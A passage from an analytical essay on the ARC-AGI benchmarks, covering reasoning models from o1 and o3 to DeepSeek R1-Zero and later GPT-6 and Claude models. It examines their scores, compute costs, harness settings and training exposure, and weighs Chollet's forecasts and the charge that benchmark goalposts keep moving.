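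OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a gain without any code execution. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarizes a long record instead of dropping its oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

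Some of the model's apparent confusion, then, came from having to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI's result shows that one has to rule out simpler problems, like lost notes, before attributing a low score for reasoning in words to a lack of grounding. Checking may still matter, since 38.3 percent is far below what the same model achieved with coding tools.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, nearly solved the semi-private games without running code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model could carry forward only its visible notes, it wrote them in its own shorthand, with entries like "retract10 to2". Only the model could carry out these instructions, but the game showed it the result of each action, so it could still test its ideas about the rules. Astra also used code when it could. In a separate test with a sandbox, it built models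 of the games and, for one of them, a script that compared its predictions with what happened.

### Learning to reason without human examples

Chollet's claim about training data came into doubt within weeks. He gave no source for it, and OpenAI hadn't said how it trained o3. In its September post on o1, ARC Prize had guessed that OpenAI used automatic verification for math and code, and human labels for less formal skills such as planning.

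But R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned to reason without any human-labeled chains of thought, *DeepSeek-R1* reports. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Software set all of its rewards by fixed rules, matching math answers against known solutions and running code to see whether it worked. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives the reward for correctness as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

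DeepSeek compared the reward for each of the model's 16 answers to a question with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, ignoring the reward for format. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write chains like the successful ones.

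DeepSeek argues that human examples can hold a model back, because people's written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them.

ARC Prize tested both DeepSeek models on ARC-AGI-1. R1-Zero scored 14 percent without supervised fine-tuning, and R1 scored 15.8 percent with it. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) concludes that human labels aren't necessary in areas with strong verification, but are still needed to make reasoning more general. The similar scores support the first conclusion. The second is closer to a conjecture, based partly on o1's relatively weak results in professional law. The post lists o1 as using no search. It is unsigned, but its author mentions talking to hundreds of Zapier's customers, which suggests that Knoop, a co-founder of Zapier, wrote it rather than Chollet.

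### What R1-Zero still took from people

AlphaZero started from the rules of the game and random play, while R1-Zero started from a language model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly written by people. DeepSeek says in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that the training data included a significant amount of written reasoning, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

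If all 16 of the model's answers to a training question are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. It has to get a right answer occasionally, and DeepSeek credits pretraining with making its attempts plausible enough for that. R1-Zero also needed questions whose answers software could check, whereas every game of chess produces its own result.

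So reasoning models don't have to depend on expert-labeled chains of thought, though o3 may have, as Chollet said. His contrast with AlphaZero holds up better, because R1-Zero didn't learn to reason from nothing.

Chollet doesn't seem to have withdrawn the claim, but he has since described the limits differently. In January 2026, he and his colleagues wrote that reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of task when the pretraining data covers enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provides verifiable feedback. They didn't list expert-labeled chains as a condition. This description fits R1-Zero much better than the 2024 version did, though they don't present it as a correction.

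The second condition also bears on Chollet's worry about grounding. R1-Zero reasoned in words, but software checked its answers during training, so the model learned which ways of reasoning tended to work. That gives it some basis for judging its own reasoning later, without an outside check. Chollet was raising a separate question when he warned about unfamiliar material, namely how far that judgment can be trusted on a kind of problem the model never trained on.

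## How well reasoning models adapt to new tasks, and at what cost

ARC Prize tested o1 on unfamiliar puzzles within a day of its release. OpenAI had put out two early versions, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and ARC Prize gave them the same plain prompt on ARC-AGI-1 that it gave ordinary models:

| Model | Semi-private tasks (percent) | Public tasks (percent) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
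| o1-preview | 18 | 21.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 21 | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 9.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 1.1 |

o1-preview scored more than three times as high as GPT-4o on the semi-private tasks. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without o1's kind of training, practically tied with it on the public tasks and came within four points on the semi-private ones, in less than a tenth of the time. When Chollet later asked why o1 had done so much better than GPT-4o, he left Claude out of the comparison.

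ARC Prize guessed that o1 did so well in math and programming contests, and only modestly on ARC-AGI, because OpenAI had trained it on a great many machine-written chains of thought. These taught it methods as well as answers, which ARC Prize described as a shift from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning. A student who has memorized how to solve two equations with two unknowns can solve a new pair with different numbers, but gets stuck on a problem that needs a method nobody taught. On this view, o1 knew many more methods than earlier models but was no better at problems that needed a new one.

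If that is right, o1 should do worse on a rare version of a task than on an equally hard common one. McCoy and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* They tested o1 on shift ciphers, which are Chollet's favorite example of memorization, and on unusual tasks such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1 did far better than earlier models, and some of its largest gains were on the rare versions. It was still more accurate, and used fewer tokens, when the task was common or the correct answer was probable. For example, it decoded messages more reliably when they were likely sentences.

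The gains on rare tasks are hard to explain if the model has learned only common methods. The remaining weakness fits ARC Prize's view better, but it would also appear in a model that had learned the general procedure but made mistakes in applying it because it was biased toward likely words.

### The verdict changes in December

By 20 December 2024, ARC Prize had tested an early version of o3, later known as o3-preview. It solved 75.7 percent of the semi-private tasks with 6 samples per task and 87.5 percent with 1,024. OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0 to 5 percent. In a post for ARC Prize, Chollet called this a qualitative shift and credited the o series with fixing language models' inability to recombine their knowledge when given a new task.

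This looks like a partial reversal of ARC Prize's position in September, when it said that o1 was still fitting a curve to its training data. In the same post, ARC Prize also acknowledged that chains of thought let a model combine learned pieces and adapt a little. The post was unsigned and may not have reflected Chollet's view in every detail.

If o1 already had the missing ability, as Chollet's December account implies, the first version of that ability brought the score to only 18 percent. The rise to o3's 75.7 percent must then have come largely from more or better training, more computation, or practice on ARC puzzles. That makes the difference between o1 and o3 seem more one of degree than Chollet's wording suggests.

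### What 172 times the compute bought

ARC Prize estimates the cost of the o3-preview runs using the price of o3-pro, a model OpenAI sold later at $80 per million tokens. For 100 tasks, the run with 6 samples comes to $2,680, or about $27 per task, and the run with 1,024 samples comes to $456,000, or $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

The larger run used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher. On a logarithmic scale, the return on each tenfold increase in compute was

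11.8 ÷ log₁₀(172) ≈ 5.3 points

On the public tasks, the score rose from 82.8 to 91.5 percent while the number of tokens rose about 86-fold, a gain of 4.5 points per tenfold increase. Greenblatt's program search had gained roughly ten points per tenfold increase, but it started from a much lower score, with more easy puzzles left to solve.

Two measurements on each set can't establish a law relating score to compute, since a straight line fits any two points, and this one would eventually pass 100 percent. The gain sounds more impressive as a drop in the failure rate, which the extra compute cut about in half, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. Each additional percentage point cost about $38,000, which on a set of 100 tasks is roughly the price of solving one more.

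### Why Chollet counts efficiency

Efficiency was central to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, and ARC Prize applied the same idea to o1 in September 2024. A system that takes a hundred guesses to find the right answer can look intelligent if the number of guesses is ignored, but a person considers only a handful of possibilities. ARC Prize therefore began to report cost alongside accuracy.

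An obvious objection to measuring efficiency in dollars is that a model doesn't become more intelligent when chips get cheaper. ARC Prize has twice revised the cost of the same o3-preview runs to match different OpenAI prices. Dollars also don't directly measure experience or prior knowledge, which Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence was based on. Chollet called cost an initial proxy and expected it to improve dramatically within months or years.

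In April 2025 the released o3 scored 2.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the grid puzzles, at $2.52 per task. By December, ARC Prize was reporting 24 percent at $0.20 per task for the winner of its 2025 contest, and 37.6 percent at $2.20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The efficiency argument is a good reason to distrust a score that took enormous numbers of attempts, but as an objection to reasoning models in general it was likely to be temporary.

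### Doubts about o3's score

Training data, as well as cost, complicated the o3 result. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public training set, and when Chollet wrote his post, ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. OpenAI didn't break any rules, since the training set is meant to be used and the test puzzles were different. Still, the test puzzles are more familiar to a solver that has practiced on hundreds in the same format than "never encountered before" suggests. Chollet had admitted in June that some of the puzzles resembled one another.

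The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was also a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41 percent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, so ARC Prize didn't give an official score for that setting.

According to OpenAI, the released model had less test-time compute, could take images, had extra tuning for chat, and had no direct training on ARC. Any of these might explain part of the drop from 75.7 percent, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which mattered most. The 53 percent is arguably better evidence of adaptation than the record score, since the model achieved it without deliberate ARC training and still scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o. ARC Prize notes that some indirect exposure was likely because the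 public puzzles are widely available online.

More thinking didn't reliably help the released model. Its quicker answers were more often right, and a long chain of thought was often just a sign that the puzzle was hard for it. When it solved a puzzle at both medium and high effort, it used more tokens at high effort.

Another reason not to read too much into a high score on ARC-AGI-1 was that it didn't require a general-purpose system like o3. Chollet mentioned in the December post that a large ensemble of cheap contest entries could reach 81 percent on the private test.

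### Two forecasts

In June 2024 Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent on ARC within a year. That forecast was too pessimistic, since o3-preview passed the mark in six months. In the forecast's defense, o3-preview needed 1,024 samples and ARC training to get there, and the version of o3 that people could use was at 53 percent two months before the year was up. A weaker defense is that o3 was no longer just a language model. Chollet did distinguish the o series from models that answer in one pass, but DeepSeek later turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model by training it further, which makes that distinction look weak.

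Chollet's second forecast was more accurate. He wrote in December 2024 that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to under 30 percent, even at high compute. The released o3 scored about 3 percent, though it was a different model from the one he was writing about and used far less compute.

In the same sentence he said that a smart person would score over 95 percent without training. Chollet and colleagues later reported that at least two of the two to ten ordinary people who tried each ARC-AGI-2 task had solved it. That is a weaker finding, because different people may have solved different tasks. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of ARC-AGI-1 in which crowd workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation tasks, although 99 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them. A model can therefore beat the typical person while scoring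 well below the 100 percent that ARC Prize gives as the human score.

### How the later benchmarks fell

ARC-AGI-2 lasted a little over a year as a serious obstacle, and ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without stated rules, lasted about six months. The best verified score on the games was 0.51 percent at their launch in March 2026, as Zeng and colleagues note. These are some of the scores, in percent, from ARC Prize's *Results*, with the released o3 added for comparison:

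| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 53 | 2.9 | not tested |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

The last column exaggerates the jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects, while ARC Prize's "provider adapter" does much the same as the two settings OpenAI had turned on in July. GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

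The gap between standard and adapter scores persisted in later models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, at 81.2 percent. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people because it lets models keep their reasoning between moves, as human players do.

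Even in the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its costs also followed a different pattern from o3's. ARC Prize found that Astra's standard score rose from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at maximum, while the cost of the run fell from $48,090 to $26,098. At maximum effort, Astra reasoned more about each move but needed fewer moves.

Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, according to TNW. This is some evidence against the view that long chains of thought explain such results. But a model can still test its ideas by playing, and the setting may not stop it from reasoning in the text it writes between moves.

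Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. Counting actions is closer to Chollet's 2019 idea of efficiency than counting dollars is, because it measures how much experience a player needs within the game. But it leaves out everything the model learned beforehand, which the 2019 definition was supposed to include.

The results of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest are more direct evidence on the complaint about cost. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent on the private test, Faisal reports, against 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner, and three other teams passed 85 percent. All the winning systems can run offline. Contest entries are limited to $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. o3-preview's best run had cost around 11,000 times as much per task on an easier benchmark.

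Chen's result is weaker evidence about general-purpose reasoning models, because contestants build their systems for these puzzles. In the same contest, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. That is twelve times the score of the released o3, which must be a far larger model.

### Moving goalposts

In January 2025, soon after o3 passed ARC-AGI-1, Chollet wrote that the benchmark was the most basic test he could design of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle tasks without a memorized solution. He considered a system that failed it almost completely unable to adapt. A pass showed only that a system had more than zero fluid intelligence, and was little evidence of how close the system was to a human.

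A critic could fairly ask why Chollet hadn't put it that way earlier. In June 2024 he said that a language model scoring 80 percent would "quite possibly" mean the field was on track for general intelligence. Six months later, when a model reached that score, he described the ability it showed as "non-zero", and a harder benchmark was on the way. If years of scaling had produced none of that ability, as Chollet had argued, then producing some of it is a very large step.

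Chollet has a reasonable reply. His June remark included a condition about training for the test, and o3-preview arguably didn't meet it. ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, well before any reasoning model. On the day of the o3 result, he said that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. One would apply that general criterion by creating new benchmarks. But the importance he gave to passing a particular benchmark did change.

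A fixed benchmark is also a poor finish line because AI companies train for it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes ARC-AGI's decline to this practice. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues described what they call knowledge-dependent overfitting, in which a model does well because its training covered that kind of puzzle, even if it never saw the test. They had noticed Google's Gemini 3 using ARC's number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colors.

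In 2025 Chollet thought that training bigger models on more text no longer improved real generalization, and he said in a conference talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), that such training had "plateaued". The progress of reasoning models is compatible with this view because he attributes it to what they do at test time. In February 2026 he expected ARC-AGI-3 to last about a year, and warned that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it. After GPT-6 Astra's result in September, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

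Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another long-standing critic of scaling, was also impressed, and felt vindicated that Astra builds symbolic models of the games. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) argued that nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and suspected that it would work best where answers can be checked. Results on ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether he is right, because every game signals when a level is complete.

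Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. The benchmark will fit Chollet's 2024 criterion if ordinary people can do these tasks easily, but if most people can't, the charge of moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.
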